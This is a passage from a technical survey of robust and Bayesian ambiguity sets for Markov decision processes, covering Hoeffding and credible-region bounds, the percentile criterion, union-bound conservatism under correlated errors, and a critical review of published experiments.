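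With one or two parameters, evaluating a fixed policy is easy. For shared wax, the engineer can compute the return at 21 values of x, spaced 0.01 apart. Every value in the range is within 0.005 of one of these, and the return changes by at most 18 points per unit of x, so the lowest result is within 0.09 points of the true worst case. Subtracting 0.09 from that result gives a valid guarantee of 56.61, compared with 44.1 from the hull. The same spacing would require about 4 million evaluations for five parameters and 17 trillion for ten.

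If the engineer has only a finite list of candidate models, finding the worst case for a fixed policy takes one ordinary evaluation per candidate. The list could contain one model in which a sensor works and another in which it fails and distorts a hundred states at once. Choosing a policy is harder, because a change in one state can make a different candidate the worst one and so change what is best in all the other states. For long-run average rewards, Wang and Si's theorem simplifies the calculation if the agent can learn under every candidate. The engineer solves one ordinary MDP per candidate, and the lowest of the optimal averages is the guarantee.

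When there are too many parameters for a grid, random sampling can replace the full worst case with a statement about probability. Suppose the engineer has a probability distribution for the parameters, draws 90 settings from it, and computes the return of a fixed policy for each. The chance that all 90 draws miss the worst 5% of the distribution is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. So with 99% confidence, a further draw has at most a 5% chance of giving a return below the lowest of the 90. The number of draws needed does not depend on the number of states or parameters. But the engineer has to fix the policy before making the draws, since a policy chosen to do well on those 90 settings may do worse on others. This method also puts no limit on how bad the return can be in the remaining 5% of cases.

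Each draw has to be a complete model in which all the transitions come from the same parameters. In the earlier example of ten floors and a one-in-ten chance of a faulty sensor, if the engineer draws the state of the sensor, about nine of the 90 sampled models will have ten bad floors. Drawing each floor's error separately will almost certainly produce no such model.

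## What do Bayesian ambiguity sets change?

Drawing whole models at random, as in the example of the faulty sensor, requires a probability distribution over models, which Bayesian statistics provides. The engineer starts with a prior, which expresses beliefs held before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to get a posterior. Ambiguity sets built from a posterior can be much smaller than sets built from general-purpose inequalities at the same stated confidence. A posterior can also represent the fact that errors in different states have a common source, but the usual constructions treat each state-action pair separately and so lose this information.

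### Sizing a set from data

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, consider how to learn a policy from logged data without further experiments. They look for a safe return estimate, a number that lies below the policy's true return with a chosen probability 1 − δ. If the estimate is low, the user can collect more data or keep the old policy.

The standard method draws a set around the observed transition frequencies of each state-action pair, large enough to contain the true probabilities. It measures distance by adding up the absolute differences between two distributions, which gives a number between 0 and 2. For S states, A actions and n observations of the pair, the Hoeffding set has the radius

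$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

With 20 states, 2 actions, 100 observations per pair and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.64. The adversary can move half that much probability, 0.32, from good next states to bad ones, because each shift counts both where probability leaves and where it arrives. Suppose half of the next states are worth 100 points and half are worth nothing, and the agent reached all of them equally often. The expected next value is 50 points, but the adversary can lower it to 18.

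The factor $2^S$ is the main reason for this large radius. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed frequency of a single event is far from its true probability. The distance between two distributions is twice the largest such error over all groups of next states, and 20 states form about a million groups. The formula therefore uses a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the groups and then of all 40 pairs. The chance of at least one failure is never more than this sum. Even with one pair instead of 40, the radius would be 0.58.

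Halving the radius takes four times as much data. For a fixed radius, the number of observations per pair grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, so the whole dataset grows roughly with the square of that number. To show how much the groups add to the radius, Petrik and Russell suppose that the planner already knows how the next states rank from best to worst. Only S groups then matter, and the radius falls to 0.44.

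### Credible regions

The Hoeffding set has to work for every possible distribution, whereas a Bayesian credible region only has to contain the true probabilities with a chosen posterior probability.

The simplest prior for transition probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which has the same effect as adding imaginary observations to the data. In one of Petrik and Russell's examples, the data contain 3, 2 and 5 transitions to three next states, and the prior adds one imaginary transition to each. The posterior mean probabilities are therefore 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13, and the posterior also describes how likely other values are.

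To size the region for a state-action pair, the planner draws many distributions from the posterior and takes their average as the nominal model. It then chooses the smallest radius around this average that leaves out at most a share δ/(SA) of the draws. With 40 state-action pairs and δ = 5%, that share is 0.125%. Petrik and Russell use 1,000 draws per pair in their experiments. With that many draws and 40 pairs, the radius would be the second-largest distance from the average, which can vary a lot from one batch of draws to the next.

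In the 20-state example, with one imaginary observation per next state, the radius is about 0.5. The adversary can lower the expected next value by 25 points, compared with 32 for the Hoeffding set.

An informative prior can help much more. In one of Petrik and Russell's tests, a shop has five items in stock, and daily demand follows a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean. The posterior is then over the mean alone, so each day's sales improve the estimates of all the transition probabilities at once.

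### Protecting only the value functions that matter

Even a credible region is larger than it needs to be to guarantee a valid lower bound. The robust value is a valid lower bound if, in every state, the adversary's expected next value is no higher than the true one. This only has to hold for the value function $\hat v$ that the planner has computed, so it can hold even if the true probabilities lie outside the set.

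Petrik and Russell give two reasons why confidence regions are too large. One is that a confidence region protects against value functions that depend on the true model, including those that would make the model's errors most harmful. But the planner computes its value function $\hat v$ from the data alone, so in a Bayesian analysis $\hat v$ is fixed once the data are known, and only the transition probabilities remain uncertain.

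The other is that a confidence region gives a valid bound for every policy at once, although the user will deploy only one. For each state-action pair, it is enough that

$$\Pr\Big[\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ p^{\top}\hat v\ \le\ (p^{*}_{sa})^{\top}\hat v\ \Big|\ \text{data}\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\delta}{SA}$$

where $p^{*}_{sa}$ is the true distribution and $p^{\top}\hat v$ is the expected next value under p.

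In the 20-state example, the expected value depends only on the total probability of the ten good states. The posterior standard deviation of that total corresponds to 4.5 points, so an allowance of about 14 points is enough for 99.875% confidence. The credible region allows 25 points because it also covers errors in how probability divides among the ten good states and among the ten bad ones. Those errors do not change the expected value, but they enlarge the radius, and the adversary can use the whole radius to move probability from good states to bad ones.

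Using this weaker condition is awkward, because the value function depends on the ambiguity sets and the sets are now supposed to depend on the value function. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), deals with this by trial and error:

1. Start a list with one plausible value function.
2. For each state-action pair and each value function on the list, use posterior draws to find the threshold that the true expected next value exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(SA).
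3. For each pair, build the smallest ball that contains, for every value function on the list, at least one distribution at or below its threshold.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a policy and a new value function.
5. Stop if the balls also meet the condition for the new value function. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, the condition fails for any one state-action pair with probability at most δ/(SA), so by the union bound it holds for all pairs with probability at least 1 − δ. The computed return is then a safe estimate. The balls may contain very little of the posterior probability, though, so a user who later switches policies can't reuse them to bound the new policy's return.

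RSVF is not guaranteed to stop. Petrik and Russell suggest going back to credible regions for any pairs that still fail the test after a set number of rounds. They also suspect that RSVF remains too cautious, since its bounds never failed in their trials with full MDPs.

### The percentile criterion

RSVF still protects every state separately, although the user cares about the return of the whole policy. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, made that return the objective. Under their percentile criterion, the planner looks for the policy π and the highest number y such that

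$$\Pr\big[R(\pi,P)\ge y\ \big|\ \text{data}\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

The probability is over models P drawn from the posterior. With δ = 5%, each policy's score is the return it reaches in 95% of plausible models. With δ = 50%, the score is the median return, and with δ = 0, it is the worst case. In finance, this quantile is called value at risk.

To score a given policy, the planner draws 1,000 complete models, computes the policy's return in each, and takes roughly the fiftieth-lowest result. This is easy, but finding the policy with the best score is NP-hard. The criterion also ignores a policy's average return. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) therefore studies a criterion that balances the average against the percentile, but shows that optimising it is also NP-hard.

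Dynamic programming does not remove this difficulty. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) consider all ways of scoring an uncertain return that depend only on its probability distribution and never rate a higher return lower. If the model stays fixed while the agent acts, only the best case and the worst case satisfy a Bellman equation in every problem. If nature draws a new model at each step, the average also satisfies one in every problem, but the percentile does not under either assumption.

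This remains true even if the errors in different states are independent, because the error in a single state is the same at every visit. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, an agent earns 1 point per step until it leaves its state. At each step it stays with the same unknown probability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the discount factor is ½. Its average return is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A Bellman equation that uses the average staying probability of ½ gives 1.33, because it doesn't account for the fact that an agent likely to stay at one step is likely to stay at all of them.

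### Approximating the percentile

Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) approximate the percentile criterion with rectangular sets in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*. If the sets together contain the true model with probability 1 − δ, the robust return is a valid but possibly loose lower bound on the best percentile return. They prove that the gap is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest span of any set, where a set's span is the difference between the highest and lowest expected next-state values it allows. As in the comparison of the box and the ball, a set's width in the direction that affects the return matters more than its volume.

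Changing the set's shape can reduce the span. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) gives each next state a weight proportional to the distance of its value from the midpoint between the highest and lowest values. Errors that affect very good or very bad next states then use up more of the radius. The planner must recompute the radius after changing the weights, because the new shape may contain less of the posterior.

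Behzadian and colleagues illustrate this with a single step that has three possible outcomes, with values 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Under the posterior, the third outcome is unlikely, but the split between the first two is quite uncertain. At 80% confidence, the guaranteed value is −0.06 with their unweighted set and 0.16 with the weighted one.

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) repeats the example and reports 0.025 for an unweighted credible region and 0.17 for the percentile itself. A short calculation with the Dirichlet distribution gives an exact percentile of 0.153, so the reported 0.16 and 0.17 are both slightly too high to be valid guarantees. Errors of this size are common with about a hundred posterior draws, which is how many Lobo and colleagues used for their credible region. A bound computed from draws needs a margin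 for sampling error, especially when it depends on a very small tail probability.

Lobo and colleagues' own method needs no explicit sets. It solves the equation

$$v(s)=\max_a\ \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}\Big[\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big)\Big]$$

where VaR stands for value at risk, here the number that the bracket reaches or exceeds with posterior probability at least 1 − α. Ordinary value iteration finds the solution, with one quantile to compute per state and action in each round. Since a deterministic policy uses only one action in each state, setting α = δ/S is enough. With 20 states and δ = 5%, each state gets 0.25%, twice the share that each pair gets when the method has to protect all 40.

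Lobo and colleagues also calculate how much larger than necessary a credible region is when data are plentiful. In at least one direction, it extends further than their method requires by a factor that grows as the square root of the number of states. For 20 next states and 99.875% confidence, their formula gives a factor of about 2.2. Their guarantee still covers the values of all states at once, although the percentile criterion concerns only the return from the start.

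### Where the links between states are lost

A posterior can link states through a hierarchical model, in which a few unknown quantities determine many transition probabilities. In the shop example, the same mean demand determines the transition probabilities at every stock level. Behzadian and colleagues point out that such models can generalise between states even with far fewer observations than states.

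Bayesian ambiguity sets are smaller for each state-action pair, but they are not linked to one another. The algorithm sorts the draws for each pair separately, so it does not use the information that high values in different states came from the same model.

In the example, states A and B are each the starting state half the time, and each has a success probability uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.8. To get 95% confidence overall, the union bound allows each state a 2.5% chance that its true success probability is below the lower limit, which puts that limit at 0.215 for both. The table compares the resulting bound with the percentile criterion for three posteriors.

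| Success probabilities in A and B | Return reached with 95% probability | Bound from separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite (p and 1 − p) | 0.50 | 0.215 |
| Statistically independent | 0.29 | 0.215 |
| Equal | 0.23 | 0.215 |

The bound is the same in every row because the posteriors differ only in how they combine A and B. Most of the gap in the first two rows exists because the adversary can choose low values in both states at once. In the last row that choice is realistic, and the remaining gap comes from the union bound.

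With 40 state-action pairs, the union bound splits the allowed 5% chance of failure into 0.125% for each pair's set. This is almost exactly right if the errors are independent, since a 0.128% chance of failure per set would then give a 5% chance of at least one failure. But if one unknown makes all the errors large or small together, the sets either all fail or all hold. Each could then have a 5% chance of failure, so the union bound makes the sets large enough for 99.875% confidence when the user asked for 95%.

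The next table shows the cases in between, for 40 normally distributed errors that are all equally correlated with one another.

| Correlation between errors | Failure probability each set could have | Required allowance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.128% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.24% | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.6 |

The union bound uses an allowance of 3.0 standard deviations whatever the correlation. This is wasteful only when the correlation is close to one, and even then the sets are less than twice as wide as necessary. With 10,000 pairs, they would be 2.7 times as wide as necessary.

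Letting every error take its worst value at once can make the bound much more conservative than the union bound does. If a deterministic policy depends on 20 of the pairs, all with equal weight, the sets allow a total loss of about 60 standard deviations of a single error. When the errors are independent, the loss exceeded one time in twenty is only 7.4 standard deviations, so the bound overstates it eightfold. The union bound is nearly exact in this case, and the overstatement comes from adding up worst values that rarely occur together. When the errors are perfectly correlated and all harmful in the same direction, the loss exceeded one time in twenty is 33 standard deviations, and the bound overstates it by a factor of 1.8. That overstatement is due entirely to the union bound, since the errors do reach their worst values together.

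Behzadian and colleagues acknowledge that the union bound makes their method impractical when there are many states and actions, but add that their theory requires only that the sets jointly contain the true model with probability 1 − δ, which allows other constructions. For example, the planner could draw complete models and record, for each one, its largest deviation from the nominal model in any state-action pair, relative to the usual size of errors in that pair. Sizing all the sets to the 95th percentile of these largest deviations gives 95% coverage without a union bound. The sets still form a product set, so dynamic programming works, and they are smaller when errors are strongly correlated. However, the planner still can't benefit from errors that offset each other.

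### Methods that keep the links

A method can benefit from offsetting errors only if it scores the whole policy under each plausible model before it allows for risk. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) takes this approach. All transition probabilities depend on a shared parameter, and the method applies a risk measure to the policy's overall loss under the posterior for that parameter. Benyamine and colleagues suggest gradient methods as one way to optimise such objectives without a Bellman equation. They also mention adding information to the state, as planners do for k-rectangular sets.

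Some recent Bayesian work doesn't use such links. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) scores policies by a posterior quantile and updates the posterior as the agent acts. But it keeps a separate Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair, so discovering that one floor is slippery doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the other floors.

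Shared parameters can also tighten a guarantee without a prior. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, assume the engineer knows how each transition probability depends on the parameters, but not the parameter values. Their method first computes a confidence interval for each distinct expression, pooling data from all transitions that share it. One of their Mars rover models has about a million transitions but only 643 distinct expressions, so the union bound has far fewer intervals to cover. The method then keeps only the parameter values consistent with all the intervals.

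Suppose the delivery robot's probability of toppling is between 0.12 and 0.30 according to the fast runs, and between 0.04 and 0.10 according to the slow runs. Since the robot topples half as often when it moves slowly, the slow runs imply a slipperiness between 0.08 and 0.20. Only values from 0.12 to 0.20 fit both sets of runs, so the range is less than half as wide as it would be from the fast runs alone.

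If no value fits all the intervals, the assumed structure is probably wrong. If the interval for slow runs were 0.16 to 0.22, the slipperiness would have to be at least 0.32, which contradicts the fast runs. Schnitzer and colleagues show that a correct model leads to such a contradiction with probability at most δ. Checking the intervals separately can't reveal this error, because each can be reasonable on its own.

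Planning with the remaining set of models is hard because the set is coupled. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose different parameter values for different state-action pairs. The links have already narrowed the ranges, but they no longer stop the worst values from occurring together.

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) presents a method that learns from several sample environments, so it needs neither a prior nor a known parameter distribution. The method gives a single guarantee for a policy's performance in new environments from the same distribution. A fleet operator with data from many buildings could use it, but an engineer with data from only one could not.

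### What the guarantee owes to the prior

A 95% Hoeffding bound and a 95% Bayesian bound guarantee different things. Whatever the true model is, the Hoeffding bound is false for at most 5% of the datasets that model could produce. The Bayesian bound takes the dataset as given and holds with 95% posterior probability. If the prior gave too little weight to models like the true one, the Bayesian bound can fail more than 5% of the time. Both bounds assume that the data come from the true transition probabilities, which a biased sensor would violate.

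Even a prior that seems neutral can strongly influence the posterior. A prior that adds one imaginary observation for each of 20 next states contributes a sixth of the evidence after 100 real observations and four fifths after five. If only two of those states are possible, the posterior still gives the other 18 a combined probability of 15% after 100 real observations. The engineer can rule out impossible transitions in advance, as Behzadian and colleagues do, but the guarantee then depends on identifying them correctly. Petrik and Russell remark that the choice of prior can make the advantage of RSVF over confidence regions arbitrarily large or small.

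More data usually reduce the influence of the prior. For their large-sample results, Lobo and colleagues assume that the agent observes every state-action pair repeatedly and that the prior eventually stops mattering. But logged data may contain no observations for some pairs. With separate Dirichlet priors, the posterior for those pairs is the same as the prior. A hierarchical model fills the gap with data from other states, which works well if the states share a parameter. If they don't, more data from the observed states will narrow the posterior for the unobserved ones without making it more accurate.

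Methods that use the joint posterior also depend on the prior's assumptions about how errors are linked. Suppose the engineer treats the success probabilities in A and B as independent and reports the percentile return of 0.29, but the two are in fact always equal. The return then falls below 0.29 with probability 16% instead of 5%. The bound of 0.215 from separate sets still holds with probability 97.5%. The union bound is valid for any correlation, so an engineer who knows the range of each error but not how the errors are linked has a good reason to accept its conservatism.

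## How conservative do these bounds prove in experiments?

In published tests, worst-case bounds rarely fail, and they often lie far below the policy's expected return. But most of the tests used errors that were independent between states. A product set should overstate the danger more for independent errors than for any others except those that offset one another. The results also depend on what the experimenters measured, because a bound can be very loose even when the policy behind it is good.

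### Measuring conservatism

A robust planner produces a policy and a guarantee, and either can be too cautious. Suppose both of the delivery robot's floors really have slipperiness 0.2. The best policy then returns 57.6 points. The robust planner, which allows each floor any value from 0.1 to 0.3, chooses a policy that returns 56.2 and guarantees 46.0. The guarantee is 11.6 points below the best possible return, but the worse policy accounts for only 1.4 of them. The other 10.2 points are slack in the bound. In general,

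$$R(\pi^*,P^*)-\hat\rho=\big[R(\pi^*,P^*)-R(\hat\pi,P^*)\big]+\big[R(\hat\pi,P^*)-\hat\rho\,\big]$$

where $P^*$ is the true model, $\pi^*$ the best policy for it, $\hat\pi$ the robust policy and $\hat\rho$ its guarantee.

Petrik and Russell report the size of the left-hand side, averaged over simulated datasets. A planner that chooses badly can get the same number as one that chooses well but gives too low a guarantee. They also take the absolute value, so a guarantee that is 5 points too high counts the same as one that is 5 points too low.

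The violation rate is therefore useful too. It is the share of datasets for which the guarantee exceeds the true return of the chosen policy. At 95% confidence, up to 5% of guarantees may be false. A much lower rate means that the planner was more cautious than the user asked, but it doesn't show how many points too low the guarantees were. A bound that is slightly too low and one that is far too low can both have a violation rate of zero.

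Other experimenters ignore the guarantee and test the policy on models the planner did not use, recording the average or a low percentile of its returns. These tests show how much performance is lost to caution, but not whether the guarantee was accurate.

### What 0% against an allowed 5% reveals

The simplest test by Petrik and Russell has one state, one action and five possible next states, worth 1 to 5 points. They drew the true transition probabilities from a uniform Dirichlet prior, simulated 200 datasets of each size, and computed 95% guarantees for the expected next value. Guarantees from Hoeffding sets and Bayesian credible regions were never false. Those from RSVF, which protects only the value functions that matter, were false 5% of the time, exactly the rate a 95% guarantee allows. Planning with the average model came closest to the true value but gave no meaningful protection.

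If a bound's true failure rate were 5%, 200 datasets without a failure would occur less than once in 25,000 attempts. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate of the bounds that never failed is below 1.5%. A calculation can give a tighter figure than this test can. Suppose the data contain 50 transitions, ten to each next state, so that the estimated value is 3 points.

| Method | Amount subtracted from the estimate | Approximate chance that the guarantee is false |
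|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding set | 0.96 | less than 1 in a million |
| Credible region | 0.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Exact 5% threshold, as in RSVF | 0.31 | 1 in 20 |

A bound can therefore have a violation rate of 0% while subtracting two or three times as much as necessary. The excess here comes from protecting against errors in directions that do not affect the expected value. None of it comes from ignoring links between states, because there is only one state-action pair.

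Petrik and Russell made the Hoeffding bounds less cautious than the theory requires, yet the bounds never failed. They treated every transition missing from the data as impossible, although a transition with probability 0.1 is absent from 20 observations 12% of the time. They also tried the smaller Hoeffding set that assumes a known ranking of the next states, and the credible regions still gave tighter guarantees. In a variant about demand in a small shop, which used an informative prior, the credible regions improved on the Hoeffding sets by much more, while the violation rates hardly changed.

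Petrik and Russell then tested two full MDPs. In RiverSwim, a standard benchmark, a swimmer tries to reach the far end of a river against the current. In their population model, a manager decides whether to apply a treatment that slows the growth of a species. With 20 possible population sizes and two actions, the model has 40 state-action pairs. In both problems, the credible regions gave tighter guarantees than the Hoeffding sets, though only slightly in RiverSwim, and RSVF's guarantees were tighter still. Every robust method, including RSVF, had a violation rate of 0%. The 100 repetitions of RiverSwim are enough to conclude that the true violation rate there was below about 3%.

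RSVF's guarantee was exact for one update but became too cautious when the planner combined many updates. One possible cause is the union bound, which requires each state-action pair to fail very rarely. Another is the product set, which adds up losses that rarely occur together. Petrik and Russell suggest moving beyond rectangular sets to reduce the excess caution, but did not measure how much each cause contributes.

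In the single-update test, the truth came from the prior that the Bayesian methods assumed. By the definition of a posterior, a correctly computed 95% Bayesian guarantee then fails at most 5% of the time, averaged over possible truths and datasets. The test can therefore show whether a bound is needlessly low, but not whether a Bayesian bound is safe when the prior is wrong. RiverSwim is a slightly harder test because the prior treated a jump to any position as equally likely, whereas the real swimmer moves at most one position at a time. The guarantees still held.

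### Guarantees compared with the nominal return

Behzadian and colleagues measured how far guarantees fall below the best return under the posterior's average model, which they use as the nominal model. In five problems with 20 observations for each state and action, they compared credible regions that weight all next states equally with regions whose weights they optimised. The table gives their 95% Bayesian guarantees for sets that limit the weighted sum of absolute errors.

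| Problem | Best nominal return | Guarantee, equal weights | Guarantee, optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 63,080 | 25,252 | 47,284 |
| Machine replacement | −16.8 | −42.0 | −23.7 |
| Population growth | −4,127 | −25,741 | −12,200 |
| Inventory | 163.1 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| Cart-Pole | 11.1 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

In RiverSwim, changing the weights raises the guarantee from 40% of the nominal return to 75%. In the inventory problem, it rises from 2% to 9%, which is still very low. Behzadian and colleagues report that optimising the weights makes the shortfall 2.8 times smaller on average across the five problems. That average includes a fall in the shortfall from 77% to 12% of the nominal return in Cart-Pole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The returns in their appendix imply a fall from 66% to 26%, which would reduce the average improvement to about 2.3 times.

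For guarantees that need no prior, the reported average improvement is a factor of 1.6, mostly from machine replacement. The shortfall shrinks by about a third in RiverSwim and by 6% or less in population growth, inventory and Cart-Pole. These guarantees also have a theoretical weakness, because their theorems require weights chosen on separate data and the experiments reused the same data. Behzadian and colleagues write that this "does compromise the percentile guarantees", although the context suggests a missing "not".

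The guarantee's shortfall from the nominal return only partly measures conservatism. The nominal return is itself an estimate, and a policy that really has a 5% chance of doing badly should have a guarantee below that estimate. Comparing the guarantee with the best possible one would show how much of the shortfall is unnecessary, but computing the best possible guarantee is NP-hard.

Behzadian and colleagues may also have used too few posterior draws. According to their appendix, they built each Bayesian set from 20. RiverSwim has 12 state-action pairs, so for 95% confidence overall, each set can miss the true distribution only 0.4% of the time. With 20 draws, their rule sets the radius at the farthest draw, but the true distribution lies even farther away about once in 21 cases (4.8%). If the errors are independent, all 12 sets together contain the true model only about 56% of the time.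 The guarantee on the return may hold far more often than that, because rectangular bounds have so much slack, but the paper reports no violation rates.

The draws also add noise. When the required confidence falls from 95% to 50%, the RiverSwim guarantee with equal weights rises from 25,252 to 33,887. With 20 draws, the rule selects the farthest draw in both cases, so the difference may be due to chance.

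### Policies tested on other models

To test the policies themselves, Lobo and colleagues drew two collections of transition models from a posterior. They computed policies from random subsets of the first collection and ran each policy on every model in the second. A policy's score is the return it reaches or exceeds in 95% of those test models. Their inventory problem has 30 states and 30 actions. Their population problem has 50 states and 5 actions, and they ran it twice with different numbers of posterior draws.

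| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, small version | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk method | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Soft-robust method | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Credible region, optimised weights | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Credible region, equal weights | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Hoeffding set | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The two credible regions in the table limit the sum of absolute errors. Some of the scores are noisy. For instance, the equal-weight region's score in the larger population problem has a margin of error of about 1,200.

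In RiverSwim, the choice of Bayesian set hardly affects the score. Three kinds of credible region and a version of the value-at-risk method that assumes normal errors all scored exactly 67.27 with no variation between runs, so they probably chose the same policy. But Behzadian and colleagues found a large difference between guarantees in their own version of RiverSwim. A better set can apparently raise the guarantee a great deal without improving the agent's policy much.

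The inventory experiment shows the opposite. The Hoeffding policy scores zero, presumably because it orders no stock, which is the safest choice if every demand forecast could be badly wrong. A credible region that limits the sum of the errors scores 370, while one that limits the largest single error scores 199. Optimising the weights in the first region raises its score to 454, which closes almost the whole gap to the value-at-risk method.

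All of these sets, like the value-at-risk method, treat state-action pairs separately. The differences between them therefore measure only unnecessary conservatism within each pair, not what a planner would gain by accounting for correlations between errors in different states. Lobo and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it ignores these correlations.

The soft-robust method, which balances average return against the bad cases, gives no guarantee but did best in the inventory problem. It also beat the value-at-risk method in RiverSwim and the larger population problem when Lobo and colleagues scored policies by the return reached in 70% of models instead of 95%. Whether a method is too cautious therefore depends on how bad an outcome the user wants to guard against.

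The test models came from the same posterior as the planning models. A policy that does well on them generalises to new draws, but the posterior could still be wrong. If it overestimates demand in every state, both sets of models contain the same error.

### A deviation budget in a simulated shop

The comparisons so far involve only rectangular sets. Mannor and colleagues compared one with a coupled alternative, their budget of errors, in a simulated shop that can hold 20 items. An item costs 5 to buy and sells for 50. Holding n items costs 2n², and failing to serve n customers costs 7n². Each day independently has a fixed probability of being a rush day, when 20 customers arrive. On other days, the number of customers follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. They simulated 100 days 100,000 times for each of three rush probabilities.

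A policy with a budget near the expected number of rushes did better than both the nominal policy (a budget of zero) and the fully uncoupled policy (a budget of 100). It performed nearly as well as the best policy for a planner that knows the rush probability. Mannor and colleagues show these results only as curves and don't state the size of the differences.

The simulation supports the budget as a way to get a good average return, but a good guarantee may need a different budget. If the rush probability is 5%, so that the expected number is five, more than five rushes occur in 38% of the runs, and the guarantee for a budget of five doesn't apply to those runs. Covering 95% of the runs requires a budget of nine. There may therefore be a tradeoff between a high average return and a reliable guarantee, and the published comparison covers only the average.

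Rushes are easy to recognise here because ordinary demand reaches 20 customers on only 0.35% of days. Even so, 29% of 100-day runs have at least one false alarm. The rushes are also independent, which favours the budget because the number per run stays close to its average. That number would vary more if the rushes had a common cause.

### Factor-based sets against s-rectangular sets

Goyal and Grand-Clément compared their factor-based (r-rectangular) sets with s-rectangular ones on two problems. The first is machine replacement, with 10 states and 2 actions. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient who is in one of five health states or has died. They scaled all returns so that the ordinary optimal policy scores 100 under the nominal model.

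The table shows the healthcare results when no transition probability may change by more than 0.05. The last two rows are averages over 10,000 random models. In the models with shared factors, errors in different states are mixtures of the same few random patterns.

| Measure | Policy for the factor-based set | Policy for the s-rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Return under the nominal model | 100 | 91.48 |
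| Guarantee over its own set | 50.26 | 52.09 |
| Average, errors built from shared factors | 98.66 | 90.16 |
| Average, independent errors | 82.08 | 74.52 |

Goyal and Grand-Clément conclude that their model is less conservative. The averages seem to support this, but the experiment compares two different sets with the same limit on each probability, rather than a coupled set with its own rectangular hull. They acknowledge that the factor-based set is not contained in the s-rectangular one.

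The sets also limit the total error differently. With S states and A actions, the total change to each factor can be at most √S times the single-entry limit. In the s-rectangular set, all the actions in a state share a total limit of √(SA) times the single-entry limit. If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, the adversary can apply all of the permitted error to that action and do √A times as much damage. Machine replacement has two actions, so √A is about 1.41. The worst-case loss of the ordinary policy was 8.3 points over the s-rectangular set and 5.6 over the factor-based one, a ratio of 1.48. The different limits on total error could therefore explain most of the difference in conservatism, without links between states.

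Rewards in both problems depend only on the current state and action, so Grand-Clément's later theorem on factor-based sets applies. It implies that Goyal and Grand-Clément could have replaced their set with its sa-rectangular hull, which removes every link between states, and obtained the same guarantees and the same best policies. So the experiment provides no evidence that coupling makes a bound less conservative.

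It isn't clear that the factor-based planner was less conservative in healthcare. Its guarantee is 50.26, lower than the s-rectangular planner's 52.09, and it remains lower when the limit on each probability rises to 0.07 or 0.09. The s-rectangular planner can randomise, which forces the adversary to divide its allowance between actions.

The gap between 98.66 and 90.16 has another possible explanation. The factor-based policy has the same nominal return and worst case as the ordinary optimal policy, so the two policies are probably identical. If they are, the 8.5 points are the return lost by planning robustly when the models tested are mostly mild. When the limit rises to 0.07, the factor-based policy also becomes more cautious, and its lead shrinks to 2.1 points. In machine replacement, Goyal and Grand-Clément confirm that the factor-based policy was always the same as the ordinary one.

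Comparing average returns also ignores how consistent a robust policy is. The published margins of error imply that, with independent errors, healthcare returns had a standard deviation of about 9.2 points for the factor-based policy and 5.6 for the s-rectangular one. If returns are roughly normal, one model in twenty gives less than about 67 points for the factor-based policy and 65 for the s-rectangular one. The factor-based policy's lead at this level is less than 2 points, compared with 7.6 on average. At the one-in-a-hundred level, the factor-based policy gets about 61 points and the s-rectangular one does slightly better.

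### Which tests contained a shared error?

The table lists where each study's test models came from and whether one cause could affect the errors in several states.

| Study | Source of the test models | Shared error between states |
|---|---|---|
| Petrik and Russell, single update | The assumed prior | Not possible, only one state |
| Petrik and Russell, RiverSwim | A standard benchmark | None built in |
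| Petrik and Russell, population | The growth model also used as the prior | Yes, through growth and treatment effects |
| Behzadian and colleagues | No separate test models | Possible in Cart-Pole, but unchecked |
| Lobo and colleagues | The posterior used for planning | None if each pair has its own Dirichlet prior |
| Mannor and colleagues | Simulated rushes | None, each day is independent |
| Goyal and Grand-Clément | Random changes to the nominal model | Yes, in half of the tests |

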